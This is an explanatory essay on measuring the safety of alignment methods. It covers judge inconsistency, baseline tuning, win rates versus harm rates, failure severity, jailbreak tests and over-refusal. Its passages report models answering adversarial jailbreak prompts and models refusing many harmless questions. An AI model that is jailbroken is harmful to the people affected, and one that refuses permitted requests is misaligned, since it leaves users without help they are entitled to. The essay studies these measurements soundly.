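Cycles may be more common in the RACO win rates than on AlpacaEval, because the combined rubric lets the judge weigh harmlessness, helpfulness and detail differently from prompt to prompt, as in the invented example. The evidence for this is indirect. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that choose between language models on a multi-subject exam. It reports widespread cycles once accuracy and efficiency are combined, but it counts a subject as cyclic if any three of the six measures produce a cycle, which makes cycles easier to find.

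Putting harmlessness first can even create a cycle on a single prompt. Suppose someone asks how to open a locked door. Answer X refuses and suggests a locksmith, Y explains how locks work, and Z gives full instructions for picking one. The judge may prefer Y to X because Y is more useful and seems only slightly riskier, and may prefer Z to Y for the same reason. But it may prefer X to Z because the difference in risk is too large to ignore.

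Scoring each answer once, separately, would prevent this cycle, because three fixed scores always have a consistent order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) also tested methods that compare the whole spread of scores a judge might give. These methods can produce cycles in theory, but they did so much less often than pairwise ranking. Separate scores would prevent the cycle across three prompts only if researchers averaged the scores instead of counting wins.

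A judge may also be less consistent when the answers barely differ on the quality it is judging. Gupta and Kumar tested this on summaries of 30 articles. For coherence, between 0.8% and 4.1% of sets of three summaries formed a cycle, compared with 25% for random verdicts. Between a third and a half of the articles had at least one cycle, but each article had 56 sets of three in which one could occur. Judgments of fluency were less consistent, and with one judge two thirds of the articles had a cycle. Gupta and Kumar point out that nearly all the summaries were fluent, which left the judges little to distinguish. Judgments of harmlessness could have the same problem when nearly all the answers are safe.

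### Did the rivals get a fair chance?

Even a consistent judge can't correct for a badly trained baseline. Mahadik (2026) found in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* that the results of DPO-based methods depend strongly on settings such as the learning rate and β. The best values have to be found separately for each model, dataset and evaluation. Using the same default settings for every method may therefore be unfair, because the defaults may suit one method better than another.

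Chen and colleagues gave RACO and its rivals the same batch size and, unless they specified otherwise, the default DPO settings of TRL, a widely used training library. They tuned RACO's correction constant c for each model family but report no comparable search for DPO LW or AMoPO. This tuning may have given RACO only a small advantage, since their results on the Reddit summaries changed little when c varied between 0.35 and 0.45. But the values of c they chose span a much wider range, from 0.4 to 0.8.

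DPO LW is the same as RACO with c set to zero, so keeping the other settings the same helps isolate the effect of the correction. However, the correction can also make each training step longer, by a factor of up to 1 + c. In Chen and colleagues' two-parameter example, the correction in RACO's first step pointed in almost the same direction as the plain gradient, so a higher learning rate would have given the plain method nearly the same gain. Longer steps may matter much less in real training, because Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, largely cancels uniform changes in gradient size. Trying several learning rates for DPO LW would show whether step length explains RACO's advantage.

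Default DPO settings may suit AMoPO less well because its loss averages log-probabilities over tokens and doesn't use an SFT model. SimPO, which shares both features, typically needs a much larger β than DPO. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched β values from 0.005 to 1 for DPO but tried 2 and 2.5 for SimPO. If Chen and colleagues ran AMoPO with a β meant for DPO, some of RACO's wins over it could be due to that choice.

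HC-RLHF's comparison with Safe RLHF has similar problems. Chittepu and colleagues chose the size of HC-RLHF's safety margin by experiment, but took most other settings from the Safe RLHF paper, which had used a different starting model. Safe RLHF also ran without part of its original design, because the shared cost model didn't use the safety labels. Adding a Safe RLHF baseline with a stricter limit on harm would show whether HC-RLHF's advantage comes from its statistical method or from being stricter. In single runs with Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF met limits on average cost as low as −7 but failed at −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all of these limits.

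Other papers differ in how equally they tune their own method and the baseline. *Pre-DPO* tested seven values of β for ordinary DPO, then tried four learning rates with each of the two best settings, for a total of 15 combinations. *InCo-DPO* (2025) searched four learning rates for its own method but used settings recommended by an earlier paper for its main comparison. Recommended settings are better than arbitrary ones but may not be the best for a new model or dataset.

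For the RACO table, a fair search would give each method the same number of trial runs, including the runs used to choose c for RACO. The same number of training steps may also take more computation for RACO, which needs a separate gradient for each objective, than for DPO LW, which needs only one for the combined loss. RACO's average win rate against DPO LW is 56.8%, so better tuning would have to improve DPO LW's results by about seven points to match RACO.

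## What does a high harmlessness win rate leave unsaid about safety?

A high harmlessness win rate means a judge usually preferred one model's answers to another's. It doesn't measure how often the preferred model gives harmful answers, how serious the harm is, how the model handles prompts unlike those in the test, or whether it refuses harmless requests.

### Relative and absolute safety

Suppose two models comply with every dangerous request, but one always leaves out a minor detail. If the judge finds that model's answers slightly less harmful each time, its harmlessness win rate is 100%, even though all its responses are harmful.

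Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts and its opponent to 2%. If the judge calls a tie whenever both answers are safe or both are harmful, and each tie counts as half a win, then the win rate is 50% plus half the difference between the two harm rates, as in the earlier toy case. The safer model's win rate is therefore 50.5%, barely above even, although it gives half as many harmful answers, or 10,000 fewer per million prompts.

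Real judges also pick a winner when both answers are safe, so if the two models fail independently, the safer model's win rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 99%.

Even when the judge considers only harm, the win rate depends on the difference between the two models' harm rates, not their level. In Safe RLHF, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of those from the final model that Dai and colleagues trained from it. The formula gives a win rate of 75% for these rates, close to the 80% that the human Elo scores imply. A drop from 100% to 49% would also give 75%, but the resulting model would still answer nearly half the prompts harmfully.

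A win rate can also make a large improvement look small. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) proposes CS-RLHF, which applies a fixed penalty when average harm exceeds a limit and learns what counts as harm from safe and unsafe labels instead of comparisons. Human evaluators compared its answers with those of a Safe RLHF model on 1,172 prompts. On harmlessness, CS-RLHF won 677 comparisons, tied 40 and lost 455, for a win rate of 59.5%. The models were also tested on 200 adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench, a public test of whether people can get around a model's safety training. The Safe RLHF model failed on 86, about five times as many as the CS-RLHF model, which failed on 17. The different prompts may explain some of the contrast, but few readers would expect such a large gap from a win rate of 59.5%.

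### A study that reports both measures

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) report both win rates and safety rates for the same models in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They compared Safe RLHF and SACPO with their own method, RePO, which penalises each harmful answer instead of limiting average harmfulness. They used GPT-4o to compare each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, under the combined rubric from the Safe RLHF code. They also used it to score each answer on its own under the 14-category rubric, and counted scores above 5 out of 10 as safe.

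The starting models, Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2 3B, gave safe answers 23.74% and 21.98% of the time, respectively. The values in the table's last column are calculated from the safety rates using the formula above.

| Starting model | Method | Safe answers | Win rate, ties as half | Win rate predicted from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 51.16% | 71.0% | 63.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | 59.50% | 72.5% | 67.9% |
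| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 72.03% | 79.8% | 74.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 45.91% | 60.5% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 24.95% | 54.9% | 51.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 68.60% | 77.9% | 73.3% |

Win rates and safety rates rank the methods in the same order for both starting models, which is good evidence that win rates can identify the safer method. Win rates are much less useful for judging how safe that method is. The model with the highest win rate in the table, 79.8%, still gave unsafe answers to 28% of the prompts. On Alpaca-7B, SACPO's win rate is 1.5 points higher than Safe RLHF's, but its safety rate is 8.3 points higher. Five of the six win rates are above the prediction, perhaps because the combined rubric also rewards helpfulness and detail.

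Absolute measures can also disagree with each other. GPT-4o ranked SACPO as safer than the Alpaca version of Safe RLHF. When Peng and colleagues used a cost model to score answers to a different set of prompts, 90.58% of Safe RLHF's answers were rated safe, against 80.72% of SACPO's. GPT-4o's ranking is probably the better guide because Safe RLHF was trained against that same cost model, but the different prompts may also have contributed to the disagreement.

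### One catastrophic answer is one loss

A win rate counts every prompt equally. If a model wins 99 comparisons by being a little more polite and loses one by giving usable instructions for a biological weapon, its win rate is 99%.

A harmful-response rate has the same weakness if it only counts failures. Suppose model A gives 10 mildly insulting answers in 1,000 and model B gives one catastrophic answer in 1,000. B has the lower harm rate and, under the formula, a win rate of 50.45% against A. If the catastrophic answer is 100 times as bad as a mildly insulting one, B does 10 times as much harm as A. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their safe and unsafe labels don't capture severity.

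Averaging a harm score doesn't solve this, because very safe answers can offset unsafe ones, as already noted for Safe RLHF's average limit. Peng and colleagues call this "safety compensation". The Llama version of Safe RLHF had an average cost of −6.92, yet 23% of its answers had a cost above zero. In another experiment, Peng and colleagues began with a model that met the average limit but gave unsafe answers to nearly half the prompts. Further training under the average limit hardly reduced the number of unsafe answers, but training with RePO did reduce it.

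Grading each failure by severity is more informative than a win rate alone. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) do this for two OpenAI production models, o3 and the newer GPT-5 Thinking. They had a model rate the harmfulness of each answer as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers had moderate or high harmfulness, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

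Severity can change the conclusion that a simple count of unsafe answers suggests. OpenAI trained o3 to either comply or refuse, but trained GPT-5 with safe completions, an approach that rewards the model for helping as much as it can within the safety rules. Yuan and colleagues also trained two versions of a smaller model that differed only in which approach they used. On malicious requests about illicit behaviour, the safe-completion version gave slightly more unsafe answers. But its failures were less severe across all malicious requests, so the extra unsafe answers were probably minor.

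However, the percentage of unsafe answers that are severe can rise even when a model becomes safer. If a model has 10 mild failures and 5 severe ones, a third of its failures are severe. Eliminating all the mild ones would raise that share to 100%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting severe failures as a share of all answers, as Yuan and colleagues do in an appendix.

Judges who compare answers can partly account for severity, because when both answers are harmful they can prefer the less dangerous one. A pass-or-fail label misses that difference. However, the win rate still doesn't show how much less dangerous the preferred answer was.

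### Prompts outside the test

Safe RLHF models look very safe or quite unsafe depending on the test.

| Prompts | Judge | Share of answers that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Dai and colleagues' own evaluation set | Crowdworkers | 2.45% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF test set | Cost model | 9.42% |
| 200 harmful requests from XSTest | Human evaluators | 10.5% |
| 200 adversarial prompts from JailbreakBench | Human evaluators | 43.0% |
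| 518 prompts, many about hate speech or physical safety | GPT-4o | 48.84% |

The rows cover different versions of the model. The 2.45% is for the version after three rounds of training, while the second and last rows, from Peng and colleagues, are for the version after one. The judges and their standards also differ. The XSTest and JailbreakBench results are easier to compare because both come from Pandit and colleagues and rely on human evaluators. The failure rate was four times as high on the adversarial prompts, a difference that a win rate on direct requests would not show.

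Totals can also hide differences between kinds of harm. JailbreakBench has 20 prompts in each of 10 categories. CS-RLHF reduced failures on malware and hacking from 12 to 2, but on economic harm both models failed twice. The overall improvement may therefore not extend to every category, though 20 prompts are too few to establish that the models are equally safe on economic harm.

Even small changes in wording can affect whether a model answers a request. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 in two ways for the same technical details about igniting pyrotechnics. It answered in full when the request read like an engineering problem and refused when the wording sounded more suspicious. Many requests in biology and cybersecurity are similarly ambiguous, because the same information can serve research or an attack. A test of only openly malicious prompts would miss failures on such requests.

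A judge who sees one prompt and two answers can't assess risks that arise over longer interactions. Dai and colleagues list the restriction to single-turn conversations as a limitation of Safe RLHF. A user can start with harmless questions and approach the dangerous one gradually. An AI agent can also do harm by running code or sending messages before it gives a final answer, which may look fine.

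This is arguably a problem with the prompts rather than with win rates, since a harmful-response rate on the same 83 prompts would miss the same risks. Researchers can compare models on adversarial prompts, whole conversations or records of an agent's actions. Pandit and colleagues included adversarial prompts among their 1,172 comparisons. But a broader test makes a single percentage harder to interpret, because the result depends on how many prompts of each kind the researchers chose.

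### Refusing harmless requests

A model can avoid giving dangerous answers by refusing everything. Rubrics that penalise evasiveness can lower such a model's win rate, but tests built from provocative prompts can't measure how often a model refuses ordinary ones.

*Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) measures this with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions that a model rarely has a good reason to refuse. The paper's method trains separate models to be more helpful, less helpful, more harmless and less harmless, then combines the differences between their parameters. The paper mainly compares this method with Safe RLHF, Reward Soup, which averages the parameters of a helpful model and a harmless one, and BFPO, a variant of DPO that ranks answers on helpfulness and harmlessness together.

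People ranked the four methods' answers from best to worst. A method's win rate is the share of the other three that it beat, so the four win rates always average 50%.

| Method | Harmlessness win rate | Helpfulness win rate | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 58.6% | 38.4% | 18.9% |
| Safe RLHF | 55.0% | 31.8% | 21.2% |
| Preference vectors | 52.2% | 77.5% | 10.1% |
| BFPO | 34.1% | 52.3% | 6.5% |

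The two methods with the highest harmlessness win rates refused about a fifth of the harmless questions. BFPO refused the fewest and had by far the lowest harmlessness win rate. Four methods are too few to establish a general rule, and the human evaluation used only 10 sets of 10 questions. Still, we would expect this pattern if some of the harmlessness came from a general tendency to refuse.

Measuring helpfulness as well doesn't always reveal that a model refuses harmless questions. When the same paper built its preference vectors with reinforcement learning instead of DPO, the average helpfulness score on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 2.00 to 2.47 and the harmlessness score from 3.25 to 5.93. Both scores came from models trained on human preferences, and by those scores the new version was clearly better. But it refused 69.8% of the harmless questions, compared with 10.1% for the DPO version.

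XSTest checks for over-refusal more directly, with 250 safe prompts. Human evaluators found that the Safe RLHF model handled 221 of them correctly and the CS-RLHF model handled 225. CS-RLHF's lower failure rate on dangerous prompts therefore doesn't seem to come from refusing more often.

Pandit and colleagues combine the two parts of XSTest into one score, weighting safe prompts 70% and harmful ones 30%. A model that answered everything would score 0.70 and one that refused everything would score 0.30, though neither would distinguish safe prompts from harmful ones. The two separate percentages are more informative.

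### What win rates do well

Win rates are good at detecting small differences between models. Suppose two models both refuse a request for help with self-harm, but one also suggests someone to call. A pass-or-fail test gives them the same result, while a judge comparing the answers can prefer the more caring one. Both models also answer the same prompts, so neither gets an easier test.

Another advantage is that the judge doesn't need to decide exactly where safe ends and harmful begins. Misplacing this boundary can cause large errors. When Pandit and colleagues tested the Safe RLHF cost model on 1,000 labelled answers, it flagged all 534 harmful ones but also 422 of the 466 safe ones. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies of about 85% or higher for their cost models. A misplaced boundary could explain much of the discrepancy, because the model could label answers badly but still rank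 them well if most safe answers had lower costs than the harmful ones.

Pandit and colleagues blame the use of comparisons in training. In their example, a very safe answer has a cost C₁ of −0.9, and annotators consider another safe answer, with cost C₂, slightly more harmful. If there are N such comparisons and K safety labels, the part of the training loss that depends on C₂ is

$$-N\log\sigma(C_2 - C_1) - K\log\sigma(-C_2).$$

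The comparisons push C₂ up, away from C₁, while the labels push it down, below zero. The two forces balance when

$$N\big(1-\sigma(C_2+0.9)\big) = K\,\sigma(C_2).$$

If N is twice K, C₂ settles at about 0.1, so the model scores a safe answer as harmful. This assumes C₁ stays fixed. If C₁ could also fall, training could keep the two answers in the right order with both costs below zero. Safe RLHF's penalty on large scores limits how far C₁ can fall, so this error is possible, but the example doesn't show how often it happens.

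These strengths make win rates a sensible way to choose between training methods that start from the same model. But win rates alone can't show whether a model is safe enough to release, because even the safest of several candidates may not be.

### Harmful-response rates and their intervals

The most useful number to publish beside a win rate is each model's harmful-response rate, with a confidence interval. CS-RLHF failed on 17 of 200 JailbreakBench prompts, a rate of 8.5% with a 95% Wilson interval of 5.4% to 13.2%. Safe RLHF failed on 86 of them, a rate of 43.0% with an interval of 36% to 50%. The intervals are far apart, so the choice of prompts within this test is very unlikely to explain the difference.

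A second set of ratings is a useful check on the labels. Pandit and colleagues also ran WildGuard, a safety classifier from another research group, on the answers. It classified 53.0% of Safe RLHF's answers and 93.5% of CS-RLHF's as safe, compared with 57.0% and 91.5% for the human evaluators.

A test with no failures doesn't show that the harm rate is zero. If a model gives n safe answers in a row to independent prompts, the upper 95% confidence limit on its harm rate is

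$$1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A perfect result on 83 prompts is compatible with a harm rate of up to about 3.5%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Even a 0.1% rate may be too high for severe harms if millions of people use the model.

Researchers also need fewer prompts to detect a difference in rare failures with harm rates than with comparisons in which the judge must pick a winner. For the models that fail on 1% and 2% of prompts, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 2,300 prompts if researchers label each answer as safe or harmful. A win rate requires the same number if the judge calls a tie whenever the answers are equally safe. If the judge instead picks a winner at random in those cases, the number rises to about 78,000, because the random verdicts add noise that obscures the few verdicts based on actual harm.

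### Helpfulness among safe answers

Yuan and colleagues measure helpfulness only on answers a grader has judged safe, because a dangerous answer can also score highly on helpfulness. On their four-point scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, a partial answer or a useful alternative 3, and a full answer 4. When they compared two versions of the smaller model, safe completions raised the average score on malicious requests by more than a point. The model still withheld the dangerous content but more often gave the user something useful.

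When unsafe answers are left out, each model's average helpfulness score covers different prompts, which can make a less safe model look more helpful. Suppose model A answers 100 prompts safely, scoring 4 on 50 easy ones and 2 on 50 difficult ones, for an average of 3. Model B also scores 4 on the easy prompts but gives unsafe answers to all the difficult ones. Its average is 4 because those answers are excluded.

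A harmlessness win rate doesn't show whether the safe answers are also helpful, so it is useful to report the share of answers that are both. In one experiment, Pandit and colleagues generated 10 answers to each of 80 prompts and used their scoring models to select the best. A human expert judged 76 of Safe RLHF's selected answers helpful, slightly more than CS-RLHF's 73. But only 49 of Safe RLHF's answers were safe and 44 were both safe and helpful, while 76 of CS-RLHF's were safe and 73 were both.

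In August 2025, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI combined several of these measures in their work on GPT-5. They sampled about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic and generated four answers per prompt from each model. They report safety rates, helpfulness among safe answers and the severity of failures, with separate results for benign, ambiguous and malicious requests. Real traffic covers a wider range of wording than a small set of handwritten prompts. But outsiders can't repeat the test, because the prompts are private and the main safety grades depend on OpenAI's policies.

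The accompanying human study used absolute ratings for safety and comparisons for helpfulness. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, reviewers rated the safety of each answer from 0 to 3, without seeing OpenAI's policies, and then chose the more helpful of two answers. GPT-5 Thinking's answers were safe 90% of the time and o3's 85%. GPT-5 Thinking won 56% of the helpfulness comparisons and lost 32%, with the rest tied. Reviewers also chose the answer that better balanced helpfulness and safety, and again tended to prefer GPT-5 Thinking. Absolute ratings make sense for safety because a model can be safer than its predecessor and still be unsafe, whereas an improvement in helpfulness is a useful result by itself.

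### Comparing whole Pareto fronts

When researchers train models at several preference weights, they can compare whole Pareto fronts instead of one pair of models at a time. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, say that one front dominates another if, for every point on the second front, the first has a better one. They compared their method, HaM, with two other methods on helpfulness and harmlessness in three training setups. HaM dominated both methods in one setup, only one of them in another, and neither in the third.

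Hypervolume gives a number even when neither front dominates. With two objectives, it is an area. Put each model on a chart with helpfulness and harmlessness scaled from 0 to 1, and draw a rectangle from the origin to the model's point. The hypervolume is the total area that the rectangles cover, counting any overlap once. For two models with helpfulness u₁ and u₂ and harmlessness v₁ and v₂, it is

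$$u_1v_1 + u_2v_2 - \min(u_1,u_2)\,\min(v_1,v_2).$$

Bold, the earlier example with helpfulness 0.9 and harmlessness 0.2, has a rectangle of area 0.18. Cautious, with the scores reversed, has the same area. The two rectangles overlap by 0.04, so together they cover 0.32. Adding Middle, with 0.5 on both objectives, raises the total to 0.41. Middle never had the highest weighted score, but the compromise it offers still increases the hypervolume.

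Mukherjee and colleagues use hypervolume as a training objective, so that a set of models covers different trade-offs. Hypervolume can also be used to report results and, unlike a win rate, doesn't require an opponent. But adding a model can never reduce the hypervolume, which favors a method with ten trained models over one with five. Bold alone and Cautious alone both score 0.18, although one is far more dangerous than the other. The result also depends on how researchers scale the scores and where they place the origin.

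For safety, it makes sense to start the harmlessness axis at the lowest acceptable level instead of zero. If that level is 0.4, Bold adds nothing to the area, however helpful it is, and the other two models cover an area of 0.13 above that level. The front is still worth publishing, because a developer with a firm limit on harm can use it to look for the most helpful model within that limit.
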